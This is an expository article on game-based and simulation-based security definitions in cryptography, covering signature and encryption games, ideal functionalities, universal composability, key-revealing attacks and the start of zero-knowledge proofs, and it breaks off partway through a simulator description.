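# Simulation-based and game-based definitions of security

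## The two ways to define security

Cryptography is the study of schemes that keep working under attack, such as encryption that hides a message from an eavesdropper, digital signatures that tie a document to its author, and protocols that let people who distrust one another compute something together. A claim that such a scheme is secure covers every attacker, including those nobody has thought of yet. Since the 1980s cryptographers have supported these claims with proofs, which require an exact definition of security. Two kinds of definition have become standard. A game-based definition describes a contest between an attacker and an honest program, and the scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. A simulation-based definition describes an ideal system, usually built around an imaginary party whom everyone trusts, and the scheme is secure if an attacker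 could achieve against the ideal system anything it can achieve against the real one.

### Why the claim needs a definition

Cryptographers once trusted a scheme because clever people had failed to break it. Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined message privacy and proved that one of their schemes achieved it, assuming that certain computations are hard.

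Rogaway's example of work without a definition is authenticated encryption, which should both hide a message and expose any tampering with it. Practitioners had wanted this for decades and assumed they could simply add a privacy mechanism to an authenticity mechanism, but some ways of combining the two fail. A formal definition appeared only around 2000. When the US National Security Agency then released a scheme called dual counter mode, Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group broke it about as fast. He credits the definition, because once the rules and the goal are written down, an attacker can search for moves that obey the rules and defeat the goal. He is explaining his own success and may be biased, but it is hard to dispute that without a definition, the designer and the attacker have no agreed meaning of "broken".

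Defining security is harder than it sounds. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on simulation proofs, shows the difficulty with the natural definition for encryption, that an attacker who sees the scrambled message learns nothing about the original. The attacker may already know that the message is in English, and no scheme can take that knowledge away. Canetti (2006), in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, explains that a definition can be so loose that it admits protocols open to feasible attacks, or so strict that it rejects protocols that withstand them.

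### Signature forgery as a game

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a matching public key, the second signs messages with the secret key, and the third checks signatures with the public one. The usual security game for such a scheme, as Song (2014), in *A Note on Quantum Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, sets it out, has an attacker facing an honest program, the challenger:

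1. The challenger generates a key pair, keeps the secret key and sends the public key to the attacker.
2. The attacker sends messages m₁, m₂, … and the challenger returns a signature on each. The attacker may choose each message in the light of the signatures it already has.
3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a signature σ*.
4. The attacker wins if σ* passes the check for m* and m* is not one of the messages from step 2.

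Step 2 gives the attacker more power than it would usually have in practice, since few people sign any message a stranger chooses. Rogaway defends the same generosity to the attacker in the definition of block ciphers, the building blocks of much encryption, arguing that a simple, pessimistic definition suits a basic component better than one that accurately models a single use. Without the last condition in step 4, the attacker could win by returning a signature that the challenger had supplied, and no scheme would be secure. The condition also means that an attacker doesn't win by producing a second, different signature on m₁, so a scheme that permits this can still meet the definition. Song also uses a variant in which the attacker may request at most one signature. This gives a weaker guarantee, suitable for keys that sign only once.

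The attacker's *advantage* measures its success beyond what guessing would give. In a game where the attacker must guess a hidden bit, the advantage is the distance of its success rate from 1/2. In the forgery game, guessing almost never works, so the advantage is the probability of winning.

A definition of security can't require an advantage of zero, because an attacker that guesses an n-bit secret key at random is right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and one with unlimited time can try every key. The standard definition considers only *efficient* attackers, whose running time is bounded by a polynomial in n (the security parameter, roughly the key length), and allows them a *negligible* advantage. A function μ is negligible if for every positive polynomial p, μ(n) < 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not. This threshold suits the limit on running time because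 a negligible chance of success is still negligible after polynomially many attempts. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare prefer to report the advantage as a number for a given amount of computation, and to let the user of the scheme decide whether, say, 2⁻⁴⁰ is small enough.

No one can test every efficient attacker, so proofs use *reduction*, a method for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem believed to be hard. *Sequences of Games* (Shoup, 2004) gives a short example for ElGamal encryption. The public key is γˣ, where γ is a fixed group element and x is secret. A ciphertext contains γʸ, for a fresh random y, and the message multiplied by γˣʸ. The proof assumes that no efficient program, given γˣ and γʸ, can tell γˣʸ from γᶻ for a random z. The attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which was encrypted.

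In a modified game, the challenger multiplies by γᶻ instead of γˣʸ. The ciphertext then carries no information about the choice, so the attacker is right exactly half the time. If the attacker does better than that in the original game, a program that runs it and checks its guess can use the difference to tell γˣʸ from γᶻ. The attacker's advantage equals that program's advantage against the assumption, so it is negligible if the assumption holds. The theorem remains conditional, and any doubt about the scheme's security becomes doubt about whether the underlying problem is hard.

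### A salary comparison as an ideal system

Alice and Bob want to find out which of them earns more, and nothing else. There are many ways for this to go wrong. One of them might learn the other's salary, or narrow it down, or trick the other into accepting a false answer. Someone could write a game for each failure and hope that the list was complete. The simulation-based approach starts from what the two would do if they knew an incorruptible referee. Such a referee, with exact rules of behaviour, is an *ideal functionality*. Adapted from Lindell's general model for two parties, with an attacker in control of one of them, the rules are these:

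1. Alice sends a salary x to the trusted party and Bob sends a salary y. The honest one sends the true figure. The one under the attacker's control may send any figure in the permitted range, or refuse, which ends the run.
2. The trusted party works out the verdict: "Alice" if x ≥ y, otherwise "Bob". (Ties go to Alice.)
3. It tells the attacker the verdict.
4. The attacker replies "continue" or "halt". On "continue" the honest person receives the verdict too, and on "halt" only a notice that the run has ended.

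These rules include two concessions. A dishonest Alice can enter 50,000 and learn whether Bob earns more than that, because no protocol can stop people from lying about their own pay. The attacker can also get the result and quit before the other party receives it, because it is in general impossible to guarantee that both parties get their answer when there are only two and one is dishonest. Both concessions are explicit in the specification and serve the same purpose as the exclusion in step 4 of the forgery game.

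In the real protocol, Alice and Bob exchange messages without a trusted party. The protocol is secure if for every efficient attacker there is an efficient *simulator* that takes the attacker's place in the ideal system and produces the same result. Suppose the attacker controls Alice. The simulator runs the attacker as a subroutine and plays Bob's part towards it, without knowing Bob's salary. It must extract from the attacker's messages the figure that the attacker is in effect using, and submit that figure to the trusted party. After receiving the verdict, it must make up messages from Bob that agree with it and look like a real Bob's. It must also halt the ideal run about as often as the attacker would halt the real one.

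The comparison then covers the attacker's output and Bob's output together, because otherwise a protocol that let Alice falsify Bob's verdict would pass. If no efficient test can tell the real pair of outputs from the simulated pair, the attacker has learned nothing about Bob's salary beyond the verdict, since the simulator produced everything the attacker saw without access to that salary.

Suppose Alice sends her salary, x, to Bob, who compares it with his own and announces the result. An attacker who controls Bob can output x, but a simulator receives only the result of the comparison. If x is a random n-bit number, the simulator outputs x with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, whatever salary it submits for Bob, because the result has only two possible values. Checking whether the output is Alice's salary therefore distinguishes the two worlds almost perfectly, so no simulator exists and the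 protocol is insecure.

Simulation alone does not guarantee that a protocol is useful. In one useless protocol, nobody sends anything and both people write down "Alice". If the attacker controls Alice, the simulator submits the highest permitted salary, and if the attacker controls Bob, the simulator submits zero. Either way, the trusted party answers "Alice" and the outputs match. Lindell makes this point with another protocol and therefore separately requires *correctness*, which means that two honest parties must get the right answer. Signature schemes also need a separate correctness requirement, since nobody can forge a signature under a scheme whose checking algorithm rejects every signature.

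### Quantifiers and refutation

Two things are *indistinguishable* if no efficient test, a program that outputs 0 or 1, has more than a negligible difference between its chances of outputting 1 on the one and on the other. With that, the two kinds of claim and their denials look like this:

| | Game-based | Simulation-based |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For every efficient attacker A, the advantage of A is negligible. | For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that every efficient test D has negligible advantage in telling the real result from the simulated one. |
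| Denial | There is an efficient attacker A whose advantage is not negligible. | There is an efficient attacker A such that for every efficient simulator S some efficient test D has more than negligible advantage. |

Refuting a simulation-based claim requires more than refuting a game-based one. To refute a game-based claim, a critic supplies one program. Others can run it against the challenger and count its wins, and for signatures anyone with the public key can check the forgery. A forgery at one key length refutes the claim only for that length; refuting the general claim requires a method that keeps working as keys grow. To refute a simulation-based claim, the critic needs an attacker and also an argument that rules out every efficient simulator, including those nobody has written. In the salary example this argument took a few lines, because one word cannot encode an n-bit number, but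 it is usually harder. Neither a thousand runs of the attacker against the real protocol nor a cryptographer's failure to construct a simulator proves that none exists.

The defender has the easier task of constructing a simulator and proving that it works. In most proofs, the same construction works for every attacker because the simulator treats the attacker as a black box and only exchanges messages with it.

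The two kinds of definition also differ in what a refutation shows. An attacker who wins the forgery game has done concrete harm by producing a valid signature on something the signer never signed. A proof that no simulator exists shows that the real system differs from the ideal one. The difference may be a leak, as with Alice's salary, or it may arise because no real protocol could match the ideal, and the proof alone does not show which.

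### Composition

People rarely use a protocol alone. Using it with other protocols, or with more copies of itself, is called *composition*. Lindell gives the basic composition theorem for simulation-based definitions. Suppose a pay-bargaining protocol needs to compare salaries at some step. Its designers can first prove it secure assuming that a trusted party does the comparison. If they then replace the trusted party with a secure comparison protocol, the whole remains secure. The theorem requires the parties to run one protocol at a time and finish it before continuing. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, notes that some natural protocols satisfy the basic definition but fail under a coordinated attack when just two copies run at once.

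His remedy is *universal composability*, or UC, a stricter simulation-based definition. It adds an *environment*, a program that stands for everything outside the protocol. The environment chooses the inputs, reads the outputs, exchanges messages with the attacker throughout the run, and at the end guesses whether it has interacted with the real protocol or the ideal one. By the composition theorem, if a larger protocol relies on an ideal functionality, one can replace each use of it with a protocol that realises it in the UC sense, and no environment can tell the difference. The larger protocol therefore keeps whatever security it had, even when any number of copies run at once alongside arbitrary other protocols. The stricter definition prevents the simulator from *rewinding* the attacker, which means returning it to an earlier state and trying again. In Lindell's coin-tossing proof, for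 example, the simulator restarts the attacker until the coin matches the result the trusted party has already announced, which takes about two attempts on average. A UC simulator cannot do this because it cannot rewind the environment, which interacts with the attacker throughout the run. As a result, unless most parties are honest, a large class of tasks has no UC-secure protocol without a *setup assumption*, something trusted that exists before the protocol starts, such as a public random string.

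### The case for each side

Advocates of simulation first argue that it is clear, because a reader can learn what a protocol guarantees from the ideal functionality alone. Lindell adds that a single comparison with the ideal system delivers several properties that are hard to define separately, such as correctness when a party cheats. One could require Bob's answer to be right for *some* salary that Alice could have entered, but she may have had no feasible way of finding that salary. In the ideal system, she has to submit a specific salary, and Bob's answer is judged against that salary.

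Canetti begins his argument with how cryptographers defined encryption, commitment and key exchange for a protocol running by itself, then found the definitions too weak when the protocol ran alongside others and strengthened them case by case. Writing each new threat into the definition leads, in his words, to "ever-growing complexity", and the definition still covers only the threats it includes. A definition that composes only needs to describe one run in isolation, and its guarantees still hold in settings its author never considered.

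On the game-based side, Shoup is concerned with whether anyone can check the proofs. His method extends the one in the ElGamal example. The prover starts with the attack game, changes one small thing at a time, bounds the effect of each change, and stops at a game where the attacker's chance of winning is obvious. Bellare and Rogaway have a stricter version in which games are pieces of program text that the prover rewrites by formal rules, and Song credits this line of work with motivating software that automates security proofs. Shoup claims only that the technique organises a proof, and says it does not fit all proofs. Simulation proofs can also use it, moving from the real system to the ideal one by the same small steps, so it is a weaker argument for game-based *definitions* than it may seem.

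Rogaway objected to the definitions themselves. He found the UC-style frameworks of 2004 long, complex and in places imprecise, and the definitions derived from them less intuitive than those written directly for a task. Lindell, a supporter, still called the general UC framework "rather complex" in 2017, though he could point to a simpler version for standard tasks. Rogaway also doubted that the derived definitions are always stronger, though their users tended to assume so. He thought the simulator expresses a real intuition in zero-knowledge proofs, where it originated, but looks more like technical apparatus in key distribution or commitment. He also questioned whether an ideal system can express every property one might want. In a good voting scheme, for example, a voter should be unable to prove to a briber how she voted, and he could not see that describing an ideal election settles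 whether a protocol has that property. Despite these doubts, he judged the general frameworks to be probably the most important work on definitions then under way.

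## Encryption, where the two definitions agree until keys are revealed

An encryption scheme has three algorithms, which generate a key, turn a message into a ciphertext, and recover the message from the ciphertext. If the attacker can only read ciphertexts, the same schemes satisfy the game-based and simulation-based definitions of secrecy. The proof is short and shows what a simulator does in the easiest case. Security is harder to define when the attacker can also alter ciphertexts, and cryptographers have several times chosen games for this case that were too strict or too lax. If the attacker sees ciphertexts first and obtains keys afterwards, every practical scheme fails the natural simulation-based definition, including schemes that nobody knows how to attack.

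### Two definitions of secrecy

The simulation-based definition is *semantic security*. It compares an attacker A, who receives the ciphertext, with a program A′ that does not. Both try to work out some fact f(x) about the message x, for example whether a medical report mentions diabetes. Both have the length of the message and perhaps some background information h(x), such as the patient's name. In the version that Lindell uses, a scheme is semantically secure if for every efficient A there is an efficient A′ such that, for every distribution of messages and all functions f and h with outputs of reasonable length,

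Pr[A finds f(x) from the ciphertext, the length and h(x)] − Pr[A′ finds f(x) from the length and h(x)]

is at most negligible. The function h deals with the attacker's prior knowledge, because A′ has the same knowledge. Giving A′ the length is a concession, since a ciphertext normally shows roughly how long the message is.

The game-based definition is *indistinguishability*. It uses the game from the ElGamal proof, in which the attacker chooses two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁, and guesses which one the challenger encrypted.

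In *Relations between semantic security and indistinguishability*, Bagherzandi, Mohajeri and Salmasizadeh call indistinguishability a rather artificial goal but a practical way to evaluate a scheme. In their view, semantic security expresses privacy directly but offers no such method. They credit Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper with the first proof that the two definitions are equivalent.

### Why they are equivalent

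Suppose first that a scheme is indistinguishable. To show that it is semantically secure, one has to construct A′ for any given attacker A. Lindell's construction has three steps:

1. A′ generates a key of its own.
2. It encrypts a string of zeros as long as the message.
3. It runs A on this ciphertext, together with the length and h(x), and outputs whatever A outputs.

A′ is the simulator. Its simulation is obviously flawed, because A should have received an encryption of x. The question is whether the flaw affects A's answer. Let p be the probability that A finds f(x) from the true ciphertext, and q the probability that it finds f(x) from the encrypted zeros. A program that plays the indistinguishability game can exploit any difference between them. It submits x and the string of zeros, runs A on the ciphertext that comes back, and guesses "x" if A's answer equals f(x) and "zeros" otherwise.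 This guess is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q).

If A succeeded 70% of the time on true ciphertexts and 60% on encrypted zeros, the program would win 55% of its games. Since the scheme is indistinguishable, p − q must be negligible, so A′ does almost as well as A.

This argument has a gap, because the program must compare A's answer with f(x), but the definition allows functions that no efficient program can compute. The gap closes because Lindell's attackers are *non-uniform*, which means that they may carry a fixed piece of advice for each key length. Since p − q is an average over messages, the difference for some message x is at least as large as this average. The program can carry this x as advice, along with f(x) and h(x). Bagherzandi and colleagues instead consider only facts for which an efficient program can check a proposed answer. They cite an earlier objection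 that a guess is of little use to an attacker who cannot check it.

For the other direction, suppose that a scheme is semantically secure and that some attacker B wins the indistinguishability game with probability ½ + ε on the messages m₀ and m₁. Let x be m₀ or m₁ with equal probability, and let f(m₀) = 0 and f(m₁) = 1. An attacker that passes the ciphertext to B and repeats B's guess finds f(x) with probability ½ + ε. A program without the ciphertext has only the message length, which is the same for both messages, so it is right exactly half the time. Semantic security requires the difference between these probabilities, ε, to be negligible. In public-key encryption, B may choose its two messages after seeing the public key. Bagherzandi and colleagues therefore let the attacker against semantic security choose the distribution of messages too, and they extend the equivalence to attackers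 who can request decryptions.

Supporters of simulation can say that this theorem explains why the game matters. It shows that a scheme hides every fact about every message if an attacker cannot guess which of two messages of the attacker's choice was encrypted, even though that looks like a narrow test. Supporters of games can reply that, given the theorem, nobody has to construct a simulator again. The ElGamal proof, for example, establishes semantic security without mentioning one.

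Both are right, but their agreement depends on the simulator having little to do. Unlike the dishonest party in the salary comparison, an eavesdropper supplies no input and receives no output. The simulator only has to produce what the eavesdropper sees, and encrypted zeros are enough because nobody decrypts them.

### When the attacker can alter ciphertexts

An attacker on a network can change ciphertexts on their way to the receiver and watch how the receiver responds. The game for *chosen-ciphertext security* models this generously by adding decryption queries to the indistinguishability game. The attacker may send the challenger any ciphertext except the one it has to guess about, and the challenger returns the decryption. The exception rules out a trivial win, as does the ban on already signed messages in the forgery game.

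The exception is too narrow. A scheme that meets the definition no longer meets it if encryption adds an extra bit to every ciphertext and decryption ignores that bit. The attacker flips the bit, asks for the decryption of the altered ciphertext, and reads the message. It wins every time, although the extra bit harms nobody. In *Relaxing Chosen-Ciphertext Security*, Canetti, Krawczyk and Nielsen (2003) concluded that the definition often appears "too strong". The problem also arises in ordinary software. One of their examples is a program that accepts ciphertexts with their bytes in either of two orders, so that it can work with more systems.

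*Replayable* chosen-ciphertext security relaxes the definition to allow schemes in which anyone can turn a ciphertext into a new one that decrypts to the same message. In its game, the challenger refuses to decrypt any ciphertext that decrypts to m₀ or m₁, so the attacker gains nothing by flipping a ciphertext bit that decryption ignores.

This exclusion can be too wide. *Revisiting (R)CCA Security and Replay Protection*, by Badertscher, Maurer and colleagues, compares the relaxed game with an ideal system, a confidential channel from Alice to Bob. The attacker on this channel learns only the length of each message. It can deliver Alice's messages, even repeatedly, and insert others that do not depend on hers. Earlier work had shown that replayable security provides such a channel if the number of possible messages is large, but the paper proves that it may not if the number is small.

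A yes-or-no vote shows how the game can miss an attack. The attacker's two messages must be "yes" and "no", so once the attacker submits them, the challenger refuses to decrypt any valid ciphertext. Suppose the scheme lets an attacker turn an encrypted "yes" into an encrypted "no", and vice versa, without knowing which it has. The attacker could use this to reverse votes in an election, but it doesn't help in the game because the challenger won't decrypt the result.

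The 2003 paper also defined intermediate versions, in which the receiver, or anyone with the public key, can detect a replayed ciphertext. Badertscher and colleagues found that chosen-ciphertext security, as usually defined, does not imply these versions, which cryptographers had thought were weaker. They proposed three new games and proved that each suffices for a particular ideal channel. Proving a scheme secure was still easier with a game, but cryptographers needed an ideal channel to see that the old games had excluded the wrong ciphertexts.

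### Integrity games

*Confidentiality and Integrity* (Maurer, Rüedlinger and Tackmann, 2012) had already applied this kind of test to games for integrity, the property that an attacker cannot make the receiver accept something the sender did not send. It treats encryption as a way to construct a better channel from a worse one and a shared key, and defines "construct" by simulation.

In the game for *ciphertext integrity*, the attacker wins by producing any valid ciphertext that the sender did not produce. The scheme with the ignored bit fails because the attacker can flip that bit to get a new valid ciphertext, even though the receiver still gets the message that the sender sent. Maurer and colleagues therefore call this game artificially strict.

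The game for *plaintext integrity* avoids this problem, because the attacker wins only if its ciphertext decrypts to a *message* that the sender never encrypted. The challenger responds to each attempt with a single bit, "valid" or "invalid". Maurer and colleagues use an artificial scheme to show that this game is too weak. They take a secure scheme with a 128-bit key and change the decryption algorithm so that it also accepts triples (n, c₀, c₁), where n is a position in the key and c₀ and c₁ are valid ciphertexts. The receiver decrypts c₀ if the nth bit of the key is 0, and c₁ if it is 1.

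Suppose the attacker has encryptions of "buy" and "sell". It can form a triple for each position in the key. Every triple decrypts to a message the sender sent, so none is a forgery, and the attacker could have predicted the answer "valid" each time. But a broker who follows these messages will buy or sell according to the bits of the secret key, and after 128 triples an observer has the whole key. Maurer and colleagues repair the game by having the challenger return the decrypted message instead of one bit.

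A scheme can also pass separate games for confidentiality and integrity without providing both when it is used. Maurer and colleagues revisit an example by Hugo Krawczyk in which the sender attaches an authentication tag to the message so the receiver can reject altered messages. The sender then encodes each 1 as 11 and each 0 as 00, 01 or 10, and encrypts the result with a one-time pad, which combines each bit with a fresh random key bit. The pad hides the message perfectly, and the tag prevents forgery.

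Now the attacker flips the first bit of one encrypted pair. If the pair was 11, it becomes 01, which the receiver reads as 0, so the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. If the pair was 00 or 10, it still reads as 0 and the receiver accepts. If it was 01, it becomes 11, which reads as 1, and the receiver rejects. If the sender uses the three codes for 0 equally often, the receiver rejects about a third of the time when the original bit was 0 and practically always when it was 1. An attacker who can see rejections therefore learns something about the message. Krawczyk's example is often described as a failure of confidentiality, but Maurer and colleagues attribute it to an integrity guarantee that is too weak.

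Even in games for confidentiality, small details can change which schemes pass. In one such game, the attacker must tell ciphertexts from random strings. In the original version, the length of the random string depends only on the length of the message. In a later version, the random string is as long as an actual encryption of the message, so a scheme can pass even if its ciphertext length reveals something about the message's content.

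Maurer and colleagues argue from such cases that a game's guarantee is only implicit in the challenger's answers and the winning condition, so readers easily misjudge it. That seems fair, but it is not an argument against games, since the repaired plaintext-integrity definition is also a game. Maurer and colleagues also prove that, for schemes that already provide confidentiality, a relaxed form of ciphertext integrity closely matches an ideal secure channel. Using ideal channels did not keep them from relying on a flawed definition, one of the detectable variants from 2003. Maurer later helped find the flaw.

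### The counting argument

In all of these definitions, the attacker never obtains the key, but in practice people lose devices and authorities demand passwords. *Handling Adaptive Compromise for Practical Encryption Schemes* (Jaeger and Tyagi, 2020) discusses BurnBox, a system for travellers whose phones or laptops officials may search at a border. BurnBox encrypts each file under a separate key and keeps the ciphertexts in cloud storage, where the officials may see them. Before a search, the traveller deletes the keys to the files she wants to hide, and the officials get the remaining keys. The hidden files should remain secret even if the officials have studied all the ciphertexts and influenced which files she hides.

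In a simulation-based definition of this goal, the simulator first produces all the ciphertexts from the files' lengths alone. When the attacker obtains a key, the simulator is given the corresponding file and must produce a key that decrypts the earlier ciphertext to that file. Encrypting zeros no longer works, because the key that the simulator used will decrypt the ciphertext to zeros. Cryptographers call this the *commitment problem*, because the simulator is committed to a ciphertext before it receives the file.

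Nielsen (2003), in *On Protocol Security in the Cryptographic Model*, proved that no cleverer simulator can solve it, by counting keys. Suppose that keys have 128 bits and messages 1,024 bits, and the simulator has shown the attacker a ciphertext c:

1. There are 2¹²⁸ keys.
2. Each key decrypts c to at most one message, so the keys together can open c to at most 2¹²⁸ messages.
3. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible messages. If the actual message is a random one, the chance that some key opens c to it is at most 2¹²⁸/2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻⁸⁹⁶.
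4. In the real system, the revealed key always opens c to the actual message.

Anyone can therefore tell the real system from the simulated one by decrypting c with the revealed key and comparing the result with the message. The argument doesn't limit the simulator's computing power, so it also rules out inefficient simulators. Nielsen's own version allows decryption to fail a quarter of the time and still shows that the key can be at most two bits shorter than the message. The "key" here includes everything the receiver has stored, and the theorem applies to schemes in which only the sender transmits once the keys are in place. A similar argument limits what simulation can achieve for functional encryption.

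Splitting the data into short messages does not help if they share a key. Jaeger and Tyagi use an attacker that asks for encryptions of 256 random one-bit messages under one 128-bit key, and then for the key. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible message sequences, but the simulator's ciphertexts can decrypt to at most 2¹²⁸ of them, one for each possible key, so the simulator succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

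The one-time pad still meets the simulation-based definition when keys are revealed, because its key is as long as the message. The simulator first outputs a random string c as the ciphertext. When it later receives the message m, it outputs c ⊕ m as the key, where ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. This key decrypts c to m and is as random as a real one. Jaeger and Tyagi regard such schemes as impractical because they need at least as much key material as message.

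### Whether the failure matters

In the test that defeats the simulator, the attacker receives a key, decrypts a ciphertext with it and finds the message that the key was supposed to reveal. This does no harm, because the attacker learns nothing about any message whose key is still secret. The argument also applies to every scheme with short keys, however well designed, so it cannot be used to distinguish good schemes from bad ones. On this evidence alone, the problem is with the definition.

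A game can make the more obviously useful requirement that an attacker who obtains as many keys as it likes still cannot distinguish between encryptions of two messages under a key it never obtains. Ordinary indistinguishability implies security in this game. With 1,000 users, a reduction guesses the attacker's target by picking a user at random, and generates all the other keys itself. The guess is right once in 1,000 times, so the attacker's advantage can be at most about 1,000 times larger than in the ordinary game. Similarly, Jaeger and Tyagi note that the usual single-user definition of ciphertext integrity implies a version with many users and exposed keys.

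But this game requires a target that the attacker will never open, and in a *selective-opening attack*, the attacker may look at all the ciphertexts before deciding which to open. To open them, the attacker obtains either the decryption keys of some receivers or the random choices that some senders made while encrypting. The concern is whether the unopened messages stay secret, especially when they are related to the opened ones, like several drafts of one contract.

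The ordinary proof runs into trouble here because a reduction that uses the attacker against the underlying scheme must open whichever ciphertexts the attacker selects, but it lacks the secrets behind the ciphertexts it is trying to break. If the messages are independent, the reduction can deal with them one at a time. If they are related, it may have to guess the attacker's entire selection in advance. For 50 ciphertexts out of 100, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. According to Jaeger and Tyagi, semantic security is not enough to prove that the unopened messages stay confidential. The harmlessness of Nielsen's test therefore does not settle whether the hidden files are safe, although the lack of a proof does not show that an attack exists.

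Jaeger and Tyagi reject the option of requiring attackers to make all their choices in advance. It would let the simulator know, before producing any ciphertext, which messages it had to explain, but some schemes are secure against such attackers and insecure against attackers who adapt. One example is a construction they use for a related point, whose key has two parts, K₁ and K₂. The scheme encrypts messages under K₂ and normally attaches K₁ to the ciphertext for anyone to read, but if the message is K₁, it attaches K₂ instead. An attacker who chooses every message in advance would have to guess K₁ to obtain K₂, but an adaptive attacker can read K₁ from the first ciphertext and then request an encryption of K₁, which comes with K₂ attached.

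### Explaining ciphertexts with a random oracle

The usual solution is to change the model used in the proof. Cryptographers replace the real hash function with a *random oracle*, an imaginary public function H that returns a fresh random string for each new input. In a scheme that Nielsen analyses, the receiver publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only the receiver can invert. To send a message m, the sender picks a random x and sends f(x) and H(x) ⊕ m.

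The simulator does not have m, so it sends f(x) and a random string r. In the ideal system, it also answers everyone's queries to H. When it later receives m, it sets H(x) to r ⊕ m, which makes r equal to H(x) ⊕ m, just as in a real ciphertext. This fails only if the simulator picked the same x twice, which is very unlikely, or if someone had already asked for H(x), which would require recovering x from f(x).

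The trick avoids the counting argument because the simulator can choose the values of H as well as the key, and those values contain as many bits as the message. Nielsen proves that the impossibility returns if H is random but outside the simulator's control. A real hash function is a fixed program that the simulator can't change, so the same scheme fails the definition when one replaces H. The scheme's security proof shows that an attacker who treats the hash function as a source of random answers gains nothing, but it cannot show that the scheme people run meets the simulation-based definition.

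### Jaeger and Tyagi's reply

Jaeger and Tyagi accept this limitation and keep the simulator. In their definition, the attacker requests encryptions for many users and may demand any user's key at any time. In the real system, the attacker receives true ciphertexts and keys. In the ideal system, the simulator produces the ciphertexts knowing only the lengths of the messages, and it learns a user's messages only when it has to produce that user's key. They use their own version of the counting argument to show that no ordinary scheme can satisfy this definition without an idealised component. They therefore prove that practical schemes satisfy it on the assumption that a component such as the AES cipher behaves ideally.

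Counter mode, a common way to encrypt long messages, shows how such a proof works. The sender picks a random starting number s and combines the first block of the message with the cipher's output on s + 1, the second with its output on s + 2, and so on. The simulator gives the attacker random strings as ciphertexts. When it is given a message, it combines each block with the corresponding block of the ciphertext to find the outputs the cipher should have produced, and makes the ideal cipher produce them. This fails if two messages used overlapping ranges of numbers. Existing proofs for counter mode bound the probability of an overlap, so Jaeger and Tyagi can reuse much of that work.

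Jaeger and Tyagi argue for a common definition partly because existing proofs are incomplete or contain mistakes. *Searchable encryption* lets a client store encrypted documents on a server and search them by keyword, and its designers face the commitment problem when they prove security against adaptive attackers. Jaeger and Tyagi examined fifteen papers that relied on a random oracle for such proofs. Most left out the details, and every proof that included them contained a mistake. Jaeger and Tyagi consider the mistakes small and easy to fix, and do not claim that any of the schemes is insecure.

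One of these papers, by David Cash and colleagues, stated that the simulation could go wrong only if the attacker queried the oracle with a key before the simulator had revealed it. It can also go wrong if the simulator happens to choose the same key for two users. Jaeger and Tyagi's theorem for a keyed function built from a random oracle covers both possibilities. With u users, p oracle queries and k-bit keys, the attacker's advantage is at most

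(u² + pu)/2ᵏ,

where u² accounts for repeated keys and pu for early queries. For about a million users (2²⁰), 2⁶⁰ queries and 128-bit keys, this is roughly 2⁻⁴⁸.

Jaeger and Tyagi's definition also reduces the number of proofs. Previously, each combination of an application, a method of encrypting long messages and an underlying keyed function needed its own argument about the oracle. Under the new definition, each component needs one proof, and only the proofs for the keyed functions involve choosing the oracle's answers. With three of each kind of component, the number of proofs falls from 27 to nine. Jaeger and Tyagi also use the definition to give a simpler proof for BurnBox. The original proof contained a bug and treated the whole encryption scheme as ideal, although the software used a form of AES that does not behave that way.

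Whether idealised components answer the objection depends on what a failed simulation is meant to show. Without them, every practical scheme fails, so failure is not evidence against any particular scheme. With them, standard methods such as counter mode pass, but Jaeger and Tyagi report a contrived method that fails their definition even though it passes an ordinary indistinguishability game with any secure keyed function. A failure in the idealised setting is therefore a reason to examine the scheme, whereas one that follows from counting keys is better read as a limit of the definition. However, a successful proof covers an idealised AES, and how far it applies to the real cipher remains a matter of judgement.

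## Zero-knowledge proofs, where the game composes and the simulation does not

A simulator for encryption fails when it has to explain a ciphertext it can no longer change. Simulators for zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by taking messages back and trying again, which works for one proof at a time but fails when many run at once. Feige and Shamir (1990), in *Witness Indistinguishable and Witness Hiding Protocols*, proposed a game-based definition that still holds for simultaneous runs. It is a weaker requirement, and for some statements any proof satisfies it trivially.

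### A proof that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and conveys nothing else. Suppose the statement is that a certain graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) has a *Hamiltonian cycle*, a closed route along the lines that visits every point exactly once. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding such routes in large graphs. The prover knows a Hamiltonian cycle in this graph, and this secret is its *witness* for the statement.

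The protocol uses *commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. The verifier cannot see what is inside, and the prover cannot change it. A well-known protocol by Manuel Blum has three messages:

1. The prover relabels the points at random and draws up a table showing which pairs of points a line joins. It sends the verifier a separate commitment to each entry.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and announces the result.
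3. On heads, the prover opens the whole table and reveals the relabelling, and the verifier checks that the table describes the original graph. On tails, the prover opens only the entries along its cycle, and the verifier checks that they form one.

A prover without a cycle can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because if a faithful copy of the graph contains a cycle, so does the graph. The prover can therefore cheat successfully half the time in one run, but only about once in a trillion times (2⁻⁴⁰) in all of 40 runs.

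The verifier seems to learn nothing. On heads it sees a relabelled copy of a graph it already has, and on tails it sees a cycle with random labels. To turn this impression into a proof, one needs a simulator that knows only the graph and produces what the verifier would have produced after talking to the real prover. The simulator runs the verifier as a subroutine:

1. It guesses how the coin will fall.
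2. If it guessed heads, it commits to a relabelled copy of the graph. If it guessed tails, it commits to a table containing a random cycle and nothing else.
3. It gives the commitments to the verifier and reads the announced result. If the guess was right, it can open what the verifier expects. If the guess was wrong, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the run and tries again.

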